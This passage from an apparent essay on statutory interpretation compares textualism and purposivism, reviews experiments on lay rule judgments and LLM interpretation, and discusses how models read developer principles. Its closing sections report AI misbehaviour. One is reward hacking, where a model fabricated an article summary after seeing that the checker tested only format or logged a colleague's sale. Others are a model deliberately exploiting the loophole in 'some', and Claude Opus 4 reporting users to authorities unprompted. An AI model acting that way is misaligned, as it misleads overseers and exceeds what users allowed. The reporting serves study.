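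Models do seem to learn something about how people use words. Purushothama and colleagues cite research in which the probabilities that models assign to sentences track people's sense of what is grammatical or plausible. Using those probabilities might reveal more about usage than asking a model for a definition.

### Newer models

GPT-4 and the open models in this study are long outdated, so its figures don't show how current models would perform. In 2026, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider ran a similar test on GPT-5, with new human judgments and fewer wordings. According to Purushothama and colleagues, rewording the question changed GPT-5's answers fairly little when the model reasoned step by step first, but the answers still did not match people's well. GPT-5 is no longer current either, but the result suggests that a model can become consistent without becoming a good guide to how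 the public reads. One possible reason is that careful step-by-step reasoning resembles a lawyer's reading more than a layperson's.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared the answers of 26 models from six companies with those of 500 people on 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models and about half of the people gave the amount they considered legally reasonable, and the rest of the people gave the amount they considered ideal. The models' answers generally tracked people's but varied less. They also tended to be more favourable to governments and corporations, and closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

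Judging a reasonable quantity is a different task from interpreting a word, but too little variation in a model's answers would be a problem for both. In Tobia's survey, people split roughly evenly over whether Fuller's memorial truck is a vehicle. If a model answered "yes" twenty times out of twenty, a judge would wrongly conclude that the word has a clear meaning.

Arbel points out in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) that earlier studies mostly checked whether a model's ratings moved in the same direction as people's when a fact changed, rather than whether a "4" from a model meant the same as a "4" from a person. A court deciding whether most people would call a scooter a vehicle needs the model's ratings to match people's in level as well as direction.

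### What better models would not fix

More capable models may handle negatives correctly and invent fewer facts, and developers could probably train them to predict survey answers more accurately. But some objections have little to do with capability.

One problem is that developers rarely disclose all the text their models learned from. Newsom admitted that he was unsure what that text contained, and he understood that tracing an answer back to specific sources is nearly impossible. A model trained since 2024 may have learned from his opinion, in which case its answers about trampolines and landscaping are not independent evidence. Developers could solve much of this problem by publishing their training data.

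Companies also keep changing their products, while a printed dictionary stays the same. Google had replaced Bard before the court issued *Snell*, so readers could not simply rerun that part of Newsom's test. Miller recommends that courts use a standard model, set the temperature to its minimum and save the results. An open model would work best because a court could keep its own copy.

Newsom responds to concerns about prompt shopping by arguing that lawyers can already shop for dictionary definitions, and that disclosing the research guards against both. But a lawyer may disclose the question she relied on without mentioning twenty others she discarded. Miller therefore proposes that users register a research plan before they begin. If rewording a question didn't change a model's answer, lawyers would have less temptation to shop for prompts, but they could still leave out facts such as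 the shade and the open windows.

The hardest problem for textualists is that they want the meaning a word had when the legislature enacted the statute, but current chatbots learn largely from text on the internet. A chatbot's answer about the 1960 ban on vehicles in the park may well reflect the usage of people who see electric scooters every day. Newsom acknowledged that textualists want the earlier meaning, and he hoped that engineers would find a way to limit queries to a chosen period.

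Engineers could train a model only on text from 1960 and earlier. Unlike a corpus search, such a model would produce an answer if someone described an electric scooter to it, but the answer may not be reliable. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that nobody has shown that a model's output accurately measures what people understand by a text. Researchers can check a model's output on present-day words against a survey, but they can't check its answer about the scooter this way because no one in 1960 considered the question.

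## How people judge rule-breaking when words and purpose conflict

Textualists and purposivists both say they read laws much as the public does. But the two schools should expect different verdicts from the public when someone violates only a rule's words or only its purpose. Psychologists and philosophers have tested these expectations by describing such cases to volunteers and asking whether the person broke the rule.

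### Four kinds of case

Most of these experiments separately vary whether an act violates a rule's words and whether it violates the rule's purpose, which produces four kinds of case. The table gives examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), in which a park bans vehicles to keep visitors safe.

| | Goes against the purpose | Does not go against the purpose |
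|---|---|---|
| Breaks the words | Someone drives a car through the park at full speed. | Someone mounts a working truck on a pedestal as a monument. |
| Does not break the words | Someone walks through the park swinging a chainsaw in all directions. | Someone walks calmly through the park. |

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida ran a series of such experiments in 2020. They began with Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs, and asked 272 volunteers whether customers with various animals had broken the rule. For an unruly dog, 97 percent said yes, compared with 48 percent for a guide dog and 7 percent for a goldfish.

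In one experiment, 200 people judged cases in which an act broke a rule's words, its purpose, both or neither. The rules banned vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station, shoes in a house and phones in a classroom. The estimated chance that a participant saw a violation was 62 percent when the act broke only the words and 22 percent when it went against only the purpose. Strict textualists would always see a violation in the first case and never in the second, and strict purposivists would do the reverse. Participants fell between the two, but closer to the textualists.

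The gap between judgments of acts that break only a rule's words and acts that go against only its purpose depends partly on what else the researchers ask. In a later experiment, 364 people rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the person in a story had broken a rule. Some also had to say whether the person was morally to blame. Those who judged blame gave an average of 4.58 to acts that broke only the words and 3.45 to acts that went against only the purpose. The other participants gave nearly equal averages of 3.46 and 3.54. The likely explanation, based on Grice's account of conversation, is that people who have just called someone blameless assume the next question is about something else, and take it to be about the words. The experiment with 200 people also included extra questions, so its gap between 62 and 22 percent may be too wide.

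### Breaking a rule and deserving a penalty

Someone can think that a driver broke the law and still not want her punished. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) asked about illegality and punishment separately. Sixty adults imagined parking in a university space for disabled drivers, where the rule allowed any car with a disabled person's licence plate. Some imagined that they were disabled but had borrowed a friend's car without the plate. Of these, 83 percent called their parking illegal, but only 57 percent thought they should get a ticket. The others imagined that they had the plate but no disability. Only 23 percent of them called their parking illegal, but 33 percent thought they should get a ticket.

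Garcia and colleagues conclude that people can find someone culpable for violating only the spirit of a law. Their data support this weakly, because each group was small and nobody imagined being disabled and also having the plate, so the study doesn't show how many people would have ticketed a driver who had done nothing wrong. More people also wanted to ticket the driver who broke the words than the driver who abused the plate. The better evidence that purpose matters is that 83 percent of that group admitted breaking the law but only 57 percent thought they should be penalized, so at least a quarter admitted breaking the law but thought they should not be penalized. The result was starker in a speeding experiment, where three quarters of the people who imagined driving at 57 miles an hour under a 55 limit called it illegal, and none thought they should get a ticket.

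Many people seem to follow the words when deciding whether someone broke a rule, and the purpose when deciding what should happen next. They might say that Fuller's dozing passenger broke the station's rule but that the officer should have left him alone. An officer can act on both judgments by not making the arrest. A judge who must impose a fixed fine cannot separate the two questions so easily, and may have to read "sleep" narrowly, as Fuller did.

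### Purposes people approve of

In 2019 the High Court of Ireland refused citizenship to an Australian, Roderick Jones, because the law required a year of "continuous residence" before he applied. The court took this to mean that an applicant could not leave the country even for a day. An appeal court called that reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. The appeal court did not make clear whether it was following what the legislature wanted or what seemed reasonable.

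Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, tested these two explanations against each other. They gave 127 students in an introductory law course at an Irish university four rules, each with either a good or a bad purpose. In one, a king sets a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. In another, a parliament bans firearms near wild boar, either to protect an endangered animal or to suppress an indigenous people's rite of passage. If people cared about what the rule's maker wanted, they should count defeating the rule's purpose as a violation in both versions.

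Going against a rule's purpose raised the average rating by 2.02 points on a seven-point scale when the purpose was good, but by only 0.35 points when it was bad, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The difference between good and bad purposes disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each student disapproved of what the person had done.

The students largely ignored what the king wanted if they thought it wicked, which is awkward for purposivists who look for what lawmakers actually wanted. The result fits better with Hart and Sacks's presumption that legislators are reasonable. But real statutes seldom have purposes as plainly bad as the king's. In *King v. Burwell*, Roberts and Scalia each relied on a respectable purpose, and the experiment does not show how people choose between two respectable purposes.

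Participants in the experiments were also told what the rule was for, so they didn't have to do the difficult task of working it out. In *Purposes in Law and in Life*, Almeida, Knobe and colleagues (2022) studied that task separately and found evidence that people decide what a rule is for by the same criteria they use for other things.

In other experiments by Flanagan and colleagues, participants' verdicts also depended on whether the person in the story was to blame for something unconnected with the rule. This finding is more troubling for anyone who wants courts to follow public judgment, because no version of purposivism would defend such an influence. Similar influences may affect judges too. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie found in 2015 that judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt if the borrower had spent the money caring for a sick relative than if they had spent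 it on a spring-break trip.

### Time to think, legal training and the need to agree

Flanagan and colleagues also made some people answer within four seconds and others wait fifteen seconds before answering. Under time pressure, going against a rule's wording raised the share of people who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points, and going against its purpose raised it by 39. After the delay, the increases were 66 and 24 points. Flanagan and colleagues think people first react to whether the act seems wrong, then correct themselves towards the text if they have time. But the people who waited also had to write a short justification, and it may be easier to justify a verdict by pointing to the words. The experiment cannot separate the effect of waiting from the effect of giving reasons.

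*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports on research in fifteen countries, with 5,794 participants across all its studies. People generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, but the size of this preference varied considerably between countries because moral judgments influenced verdicts more in some than in others. Legal experts were more textualist than laypeople because they were readier to put their moral views aside. Legal training made no difference to the pattern in the 2020 experiment with 200 people, but that sample was much smaller and the volunteers reported their own legal training.

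Hannikainen's research also suggests why lawyers might become textualists. Participants judged whether someone had broken a rule, and some had an incentive to give the same answer as a partner they could not communicate with. They followed the rule's literal meaning more closely than participants without that incentive.

A little arithmetic explains why this makes sense. If a share *p* of people favour one answer, two people picked at random will agree with probability

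*p² + (1 − p)²*

Suppose that 60 percent of people think it fair to excuse a guide dog, while 95 percent accept that it is a dog. Two players who each follow their own sense of fairness will agree 52 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.16). If both instead judge by whether the animal is a dog, they will agree about 90 percent of the time. A player who wants to match a stranger should therefore follow the rule's words, even if she thinks the result unfair.

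### The same cases put to language models

Researchers have also tested language models on these cases, but a model might do well simply because it has read the published experiments. For *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025, revised August 2026), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan therefore wrote new cases to match the old ones. In the restaurant case, for example, a squawking parrot replaced a naughty monkey. They gave either the old or the new cases to 115 people and to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, finishing in January 2025, before the new cases were online. All four models, now outdated, responded to both words and purpose in the new cases. People unexpectedly gave the words slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, and so did every model.

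Nunes and colleagues repeated the test on Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, changing the instructions and reversing the answer scale. The models' average ratings still followed people's closely, with a median correlation of 0.91 and a lowest value of 0.78. (A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise and fall exactly together.) These results look much better than the models' record on insurance disputes, where rewording the question often reversed the verdict. But half of the cases tested are easy ones in which words and purpose agree, such as the unruly dog, and a model that gets those right will score well even if it differs from people on the guide dog. Nunes and colleagues also didn't test a negative version of the question, the kind of rewording that had caused much of the inconsistency in the insurance disputes.

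They also told models either that they had only four seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for fifteen, though this could not affect how long the models worked on an answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash still gave purpose less weight when told to reflect, as people had, which suggests that they were partly imitating human answers. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to reflect.

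For a fairer test of reflection, Nunes and colleagues varied how much models released by early July 2026 could reason before answering. People become more textualist when they have to wait, but none of the five models did so with more reasoning. The verdicts of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not detectably change. Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly less textualist, with a breach of the rule's wording raising the chance of a violation verdict by 79 percentage points at low reasoning effort and 69 at high effort. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low.

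All these tests give the model one rule at a time, whereas a statute has many. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares the two situations using a set of 57 rules. Each model judged whether a scenario broke a particular rule, five times given the whole set and five times given only that rule. The models tended to find fewer violations when given the whole set, so a model may apply a rule more strictly in isolation than in its usual setting.

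### From how people judge to how courts should read

These findings can guide courts only if there is a further argument that courts ought to judge as the public does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few researchers in the field think that the law should generally adopt lay views. Some argue that criminal law should, because people are more likely to obey laws that match their own judgments or because doing so is more democratic. Others have studied a lay concept and argued that the law should reject it. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, for example, argue that a bias distorts the ordinary idea of acting intentionally.

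Fair warning provides one such argument, but it supports only acquittals. If only about a fifth of people think that an act outside a rule's words breaks the rule, then convicting Fuller's man with the pillow would surprise most of the public, which is a reason not to stretch a criminal statute to fit its purpose. The argument does not justify convicting the passenger who dozed off, even if most people think he broke the rule, because an acquittal would not take him unfairly by surprise. Public judgment thus supports something close to lenity rather than textualism in general. It may not support ordinary meaning either, because people often expect a statute's words to have technical senses, which is why *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* proposes a presumption in favour of legal meanings.

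*Legal Interpretation as Coordination* (2025) makes a different argument, close to Schauer's defence of plain meaning as a way for people to coordinate. It describes judges as trying, to some extent, to match the readings of other judges, officials and society at large, much as the players in Hannikainen's game tried to match each other. The argument assumes only that people find it easier to agree about words than about fairness, not that the public is right about rules.

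Judges who rely on their own sense of a rule sometimes disagree about what it covers. Fuller imagined a military truck mounted as a memorial in a park that bans vehicles. If judges divided over whether it is a "vehicle" as the people in Tobia's survey did, two judges deciding independently would agree only about half the time. But if 99 percent of judges would excuse the surgeon of Bologna, who drew blood in the street to treat a patient despite a law against drawing blood there, two of them would agree about 98 percent of the time. The need to coordinate therefore supports following clear words in most cases, but also an exception for results that almost everyone rejects, which is roughly what the absurdity doctrine allows.

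Unlike most people who apply rules, judges have weeks to think and usually have to give reasons, which makes them more like the participants who waited and wrote a justification. A police officer who finds a man asleep in a railway station at three in the morning is closer to the participants who had four seconds. Flanagan and colleagues expect such quick decisions to depend heavily on the officer's own moral values, and many never reach a court.

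## How AI systems read the rules written for them

A chatbot has about as little time to decide as that officer. Within seconds, it must apply its developer's principles for how it should behave, written mostly in plain English, to requests the drafters never pictured. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue that methods of legal interpretation could guide AI systems in doing this. They say the developer of a system that follows legal rules must, among other decisions, choose between textualism and purposivism. They think canons could help with ambiguous principles, but that AI systems cannot yet do the moral reasoning that some purposivists, such as Barak, expect of judges. They expect this to change as the systems improve.

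### How a principle gets into a model

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how written principles shape a model under Constitutional AI, a training method from the developer Anthropic. A model that has learned only to be helpful answers a batch of harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer against a principle drawn at random from a list, and the model rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. That model then produces pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits another random principle, and the developers use these choices to train the model further.

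Much of the interpretation therefore happens before anyone uses the finished model. Whether the judge model limits "harm" to bodily injury or includes damage to someone's reputation, its choices train the finished model to read the word the same way. The judge model may also switch between the two readings. He and colleagues compare the stages to legislation, adjudication and enforcement, but note that no appeal court keeps the judge model to one method and no step checks whether a principle applies to the case at all. There is also no equivalent of legislative history, although OpenAI now publishes a log of changes to its own principles and essays explaining them.

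In their opening example, they told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer would do more harm than good. The law's wording supports both decisions, since infection and confinement are both harms. GPT-4 is long outdated, but a better model would face the same ambiguity.

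### What OpenAI tells its models about unforeseen cases

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people to choose and act for themselves, and working with care. OpenAI called faithfulness to human intent "the foundation", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explained that models need good judgment in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address".

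In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new passage on such situations, where OpenAI rejects two ways of reading an instruction. A model that follows instructions only literally fails where its abilities matter most, in cases that the people directing it "did not fully anticipate". A model that decides for itself what a person truly wants substitutes its judgment for theirs. For example, a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this with her, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has made. Holmes was similarly wary of guesses in the stolen airplane case.

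An AI model can often ask what to do in an unclear case instead of guessing, whereas a court cannot ask the legislature. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, reports that under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. In one of the Spec's examples, an AI agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with her before paying one whose bank details have changed. Her instruction literally covers that bill, but paying it may not serve her purpose, because a fraudster could have changed the details.

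OpenAI's Model Spec leans towards following a person's actual intent, within the limits of their words. As KIberblick notes, preferences that a model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. Hart and Sacks also treated the text as a limit, but they asked what a reasonable legislature would have wanted, whereas a model following the Spec is mostly interpreting a real person who can be asked what they meant.

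How strictly the wording applies depends on the rule. According to Mowshowitz, users can override some of the Spec's principles only by explicitly saying so, but can override its weaker guidelines by implication. Under one new rule, which works much like a clear statement rule, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Restrictions can extend beyond their literal words, since a model should not evade them by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly.

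OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, "including those in this document". This is harder, because a model in the middle of a conversation usually has nobody at OpenAI to ask. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) says that the preamble should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply the Spec, and that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. Chief Justice Marshall gave a statute's title a similar role, since it could help clarify doubtful words but could not control plain ones. But a statement of aims may support both sides of a dispute. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) began with three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A user who wants help with a savage but lawful satire could appeal to the first goal,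 and a cautious model could refuse because of the third.

Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already support the answers in many of the new examples, so the examples do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. In Hart's terms, they illustrate the core but not the penumbra. OpenAI can at least add better examples quickly, whereas Congress took fourteen years to add aircraft to the stolen-vehicle law. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a living document that changes as the company finds "new cases that require specification". But amending the Spec does not immediately change the models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they do not yet fully reflect it.

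### Anthropic's emphasis on character

Anthropic calls its equivalent of OpenAI's Spec a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's revision has, if anything, widened the difference. A description of good character specifies what to do less exactly than a rule does, so a model applying it to an unforeseen case presumably has to rely more on the drafters' purpose.

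Some principles from the original research on Constitutional AI were broad standards. One told the judge model to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Dictionary definitions of those words don't determine whether such a person would help a student with an essay due in an hour. A principle this broad is hard to misapply by reading it too literally, which helps when nobody can list the cases in advance. But two readers with different ideas of wisdom can both claim to have followed it.

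### Twelve readers and one rule

He and colleagues measured how much models disagree about rules like these. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which differs from its 2026 one, and reworded each as a command. For instance, a request to choose the answer that most supports freedom and equality became a rule that every answer "must support and encourage" them.

One study drew 5,000 English conversations at random from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama, all now outdated) judged, yes or no, whether ChatGPT's answer complied with a rule. The study tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations and used the full 5,000 only for rules that had caused the most disagreement.

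They also wrote twelve reading strategies that they could add to a model's instructions. "Narrow" is their version of textualism, and "Broad" is their version of purposivism. The other ten adapt canons from Scalia and Garner's handbook, such as giving words their ordinary meaning or assuming that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a text.

To score disagreement, they used entropy, a measure from information theory of how uncertain an outcome is. If a share *p* of the readers answer yes, the entropy in bits is

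*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

If twelve readers all agree, the entropy of their answers is 0. If they split 6 to 6, it is 1 bit, the highest possible score for a yes-or-no question, because the answer of a reader picked at random is then as uncertain as a coin toss. Even a single dissenter raises the score to about 0.41, and a split of 8 to 4 raises it to about 0.92. Entropy does not show who is right, since twelve readers who all make the same mistake also score 0.

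### Where the models disagreed

When no strategy was named, the five models disagreed about 20 of the 56 rules in more than half of the conversations. One dissenter was enough for a conversation to count as divided, so even a fairly low rate of unusual answers can produce this result. If each model independently gave an unusual answer 13 percent of the time, all five would agree only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). For two rules, though, the models were divided in more than 85 percent of conversations. Under the same assumption, that would require each model to give an unusual answer nearly a third of the time.

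One of those two rules required an answer to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. Many of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with equality. A model judging a reply about a spreadsheet could decide that it breaks the rule because it never mentions equality, or that it follows the rule because nothing in it denies equality. This was less of a problem with the original principle, because the model only had to choose the better of two answers. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from rewriting comparisons as requirements.

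The disagreement over this rule also seems to have little to do with textualism and purposivism. When He and colleagues had one of the five models judge it under different strategies, the answers hardly changed, and the entropy peaked at 0.029. That model apparently treated silence the same way whatever strategy it was told to use.

To find out how the models read rules by default, He and colleagues looked at conversations where the Narrow and Broad strategies led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which of the two verdicts the model gave without a strategy. All five models leaned towards Broad overall, most strongly on rules about supporting life and liberty and about minimizing existential risks. Most of them leaned towards Narrow on a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism.

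A tendency to read rules broadly is not necessarily purposivist. In *Yeskey*, the textualist Scalia read a disability law broadly, and in the clergyman's case Brewer used purpose to narrow a labour law. The models' default verdicts often matched the General Terms strategy, which comes from Scalia and Garner's textualist handbook. They were least like the Omitted Case strategy, which is based on a canon against adding to a text what its drafters left out. The models therefore tended to read general words broadly, which either school might approve of in a particular case.

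Reading a rule broadly can be dangerous when the rule is vague. One principle that He and colleagues mention favoured answers "less risky for humanity in the long run", which a broad reader might take as permission to act against a user for everyone else's good. Anthropic's researchers reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct that seemed "egregiously immoral", though the company had not explicitly told it to. While offering this behaviour as an illustration, He and colleagues accept that it is difficult to show that any principle caused it.

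### Naming a strategy

He and colleagues then took the five rules that had divided the panel most and told all five models to use the same strategy, trying each of the twelve strategies in turn. Almost any shared strategy reduced disagreement, which was at or near its highest when no strategy was named. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring "solely" humanity's benefit.

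They had chosen these rules because the models disagreed so much about them without a strategy, so almost any new instructions would probably have reduced the disagreement somewhat. Permitting fewer strategies can also increase entropy, although they argue that it can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. If eleven of twelve readers agree and a developer keeps only the dissenter and one of the others, entropy rises from 0.41 to 1 bit. Disagreement is certain to disappear only if every reader uses the same strategy and applies it in the same way.

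Even with these reservations, the result fits Schauer's defence of plain meaning as a way for judges to coordinate. It gives less support to plain meaning in particular, since readers can coordinate on other methods too. (Which method an AI system should use in an unforeseen case is a separate question.)

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

A developer can also change the rule. He and colleagues gave a single judge model each of the twelve strategies in turn, so that it stood in for twelve readers, and picked the five rules that divided these readers most. For each rule, they gave a smaller model three conversations that had split the readers and had it propose ten rewrites. They kept the rewrite with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the gains became negligible. They also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning,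 rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for changing few characters of the original rule.

The table gives the average entropy over the 5,000 conversations before and after the best rewrite.

| Subject of the rule | Original demand | Rewritten demand | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" them | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
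| Privacy, property and related rights | "respect" them | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | "respect" it | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | "minimize" them | "prioritize actions that reduce" global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" them | "prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

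Disagreement fell most for the rule on threats to humanity, where it almost disappeared, dropping from an average of 0.413 to 0.033. An average of 0.413 could mean that about one reader in twelve dissented in every conversation, or that the readers split evenly in two conversations out of five and agreed in the rest. The readers were all one model under twelve sets of instructions, and the same model had guided the choice of rewrites, so the figures do not show that different models would agree about the new wording.

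### What the rewrites gave up

The first three rewrites in the table turn a requirement into a prohibition. Suppose a user remarks that he approves of torturing prisoners and asks how to spell "interrogation". The original rule requires the AI system to object to torture, but the rewrite lets it spell the word without objecting.

Taken literally, the original rule required a reply about a cake recipe to speak out against slavery, which its drafters can hardly have wanted. The rule was overinclusive, and readers had to decide whether to make an exception for the recipe. The rewrite avoids this problem because no one would read a cake recipe as promoting torture. But if the drafters did want a model to object when a user praises torture, the new rule is underinclusive. A narrower fix would have kept "discourage and oppose" but limited it to conversations where torture comes up, although readers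 would then have disagreed about when it does.

Low entropy alone does not show whether a rewrite made a rule clearer or emptier. A rule that every answer must contain at least one word would score 0. He and colleagues guarded against this by limiting edits and by asking seven people to judge how far the rewrites changed the meaning. The limit on edits is weak protection, since inserting "not" changes only a few characters and can reverse a rule. The human judgments are better protection, and most of the seven saw no substantial change in the selected rewrites. But someone comparing two sentences about torture may not think of the user with the spelling question.

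He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule-maker intended, and that people sometimes have good reason to want a rule left ambiguous. A developer could check for a match with fairly little effort by collecting the conversations that are judged differently under the old and new wordings and asking the people who drafted the rule which verdict they wanted. Courts can seldom ask the drafters of an old statute what they wanted.

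## Letter, purpose or caution as a policy for an AI in an unforeseen case

A developer who learns that an AI system's rule has misfired can ask the drafters what they wanted and rewrite the rule, but the system has to handle the case before then. Value extension is the task of deciding what a value or rule given to an AI system requires in a case its drafters did not foresee.

Kolt and colleagues ask the developer to choose between textualism and purposivism. The absurdity doctrine and the rule of lenity suggest two more options, which makes four policies:

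- *Letter*: apply the words in their ordinary meaning.
- *Purpose*: do what serves the rule's aim, as far as the words allow.
- *Letter with an exception*: apply the words unless no reasonable person could approve of the result.
- *Caution*: when in doubt, take the narrower view of what the system may do, or ask.

### A patient's own voice

Suppose a company, thinking of scam calls and chatbots that claim to be people, tells its voice assistant never to impersonate a human. A woman who lost her speech in a stroke wants to phone her sister, and asks the assistant to use a voice cloned from old recordings of her to read out what she types.

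Whether the letter of the rule covers this depends on what "impersonate" means. One dictionary sense includes a comedian who imitates the president without fooling anyone, and that sense covers the assistant too. But in ordinary use, an impersonator usually passes himself off as someone else, and both the words and the voice are the caller's own, so a textualist could reasonably allow the cloned voice. If the company had added that impersonation "includes imitating a real person's voice", the letter would plainly forbid the clone, and an assistant that followed it could offer the caller only a stock synthetic voice.

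An assistant that follows purpose would probably use the clone. If the rule is meant to stop people from being misled about who they are dealing with, it does not apply here, because the sister really is dealing with the patient. If it is meant to let people know when a machine is talking, the assistant should say so at the start of the call. A short announcement satisfies both purposes. Courts seldom have this option, since they usually judge an act that is already over. A call to a bank that recognises customers by voice is harder. The patient is who she says she is, but an assistant that will pass the bank's check for her may also pass it for a thief who has her recordings.

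An assistant that follows the letter of its rules, with an exception for absurd results, has to ask how bad a refusal would be. Losing her own voice a second time would hurt the patient, but a reasonable developer could defend a flat ban on voice clones because the assistant cannot tell her from the thief. The exception would apply if the device had no other voice, because a refusal would then leave her unable to speak at all.

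A cautious assistant would use the stock voice for now and ask. It should ask the patient's sister or the company rather than the patient, because she has already said what she wants and the rule protects the people she calls.

### When a word turns out to name two things

The doubt about "impersonate" is whether a borderline case falls under the word. A rule is harder to apply when people learn that an idea it relied on covers two separate things. Suppose the assistant must also say only what the user "means to say". The authors pictured the patient typing a sentence and then pressing a key to have it spoken. Years later she gets an implant that reads speech signals from her brain. Researchers find that silently composing a sentence and deciding to say it aloud produce separate signals, and that the first often occurs without the second. For example, she may compose a furious reply to her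 sister and decide to keep it to herself. Either composing a sentence or deciding to say it could arguably count as "meaning to say" it.

Evidence of how people used the phrase will not settle this, because they had little reason to distinguish the two senses. The problem resembles the contract for cotton on the *Peerless*, when two ships had that name. The letter is ambiguous, so an absurdity exception has no clear words to override. A reader could still use absurdity to choose between the senses, and would reject one that led to broadcasting the patient's private thoughts.

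Purpose is more helpful. If the rule is meant to give the patient control over what others hear, her decision to speak is what counts. But the drafters may also have wanted her to converse at a natural speed, and waiting for a clear decision before every sentence would slow her down. They never had to decide whether control or speed mattered more, so the system would have to decide.

A cautious system could speak only when it detects both signals. That would work for most sentences, but it might silence her when she tries to shout a warning before she has consciously decided to.

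### Meeting the words and missing the point

The usual worry about an AI that follows the letter is specification gaming. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), following Krakovna and colleagues, defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models for specification gaming in eight settings. In one, a model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of a quarter. The valid sales fell short of its quota, but it could reach the quota by, for example, logging a colleague's sale as its own. In another, the file describing one of the model's tasks was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work, saw that the program checked only the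 format, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen. All the frontier models tested, which are now outdated, gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning aimed at better reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent.

These examples are weaker evidence against following the letter of an instruction than they seem. Nobody would read an instruction to record confirmed sales as covering a colleague's sales. A model that logs a colleague's sale meets the metric used to judge it but breaks the instruction, so a textualist would condemn it too.

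Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, studied something closer to a legal loophole. They told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. It had not misunderstood the request, because when asked what the user wanted, it correctly answered "more than one" every time. Even here, ordinary meaning would have closed the loophole, because a competent speaker who asks for some rings normally conveys that one is not enough.

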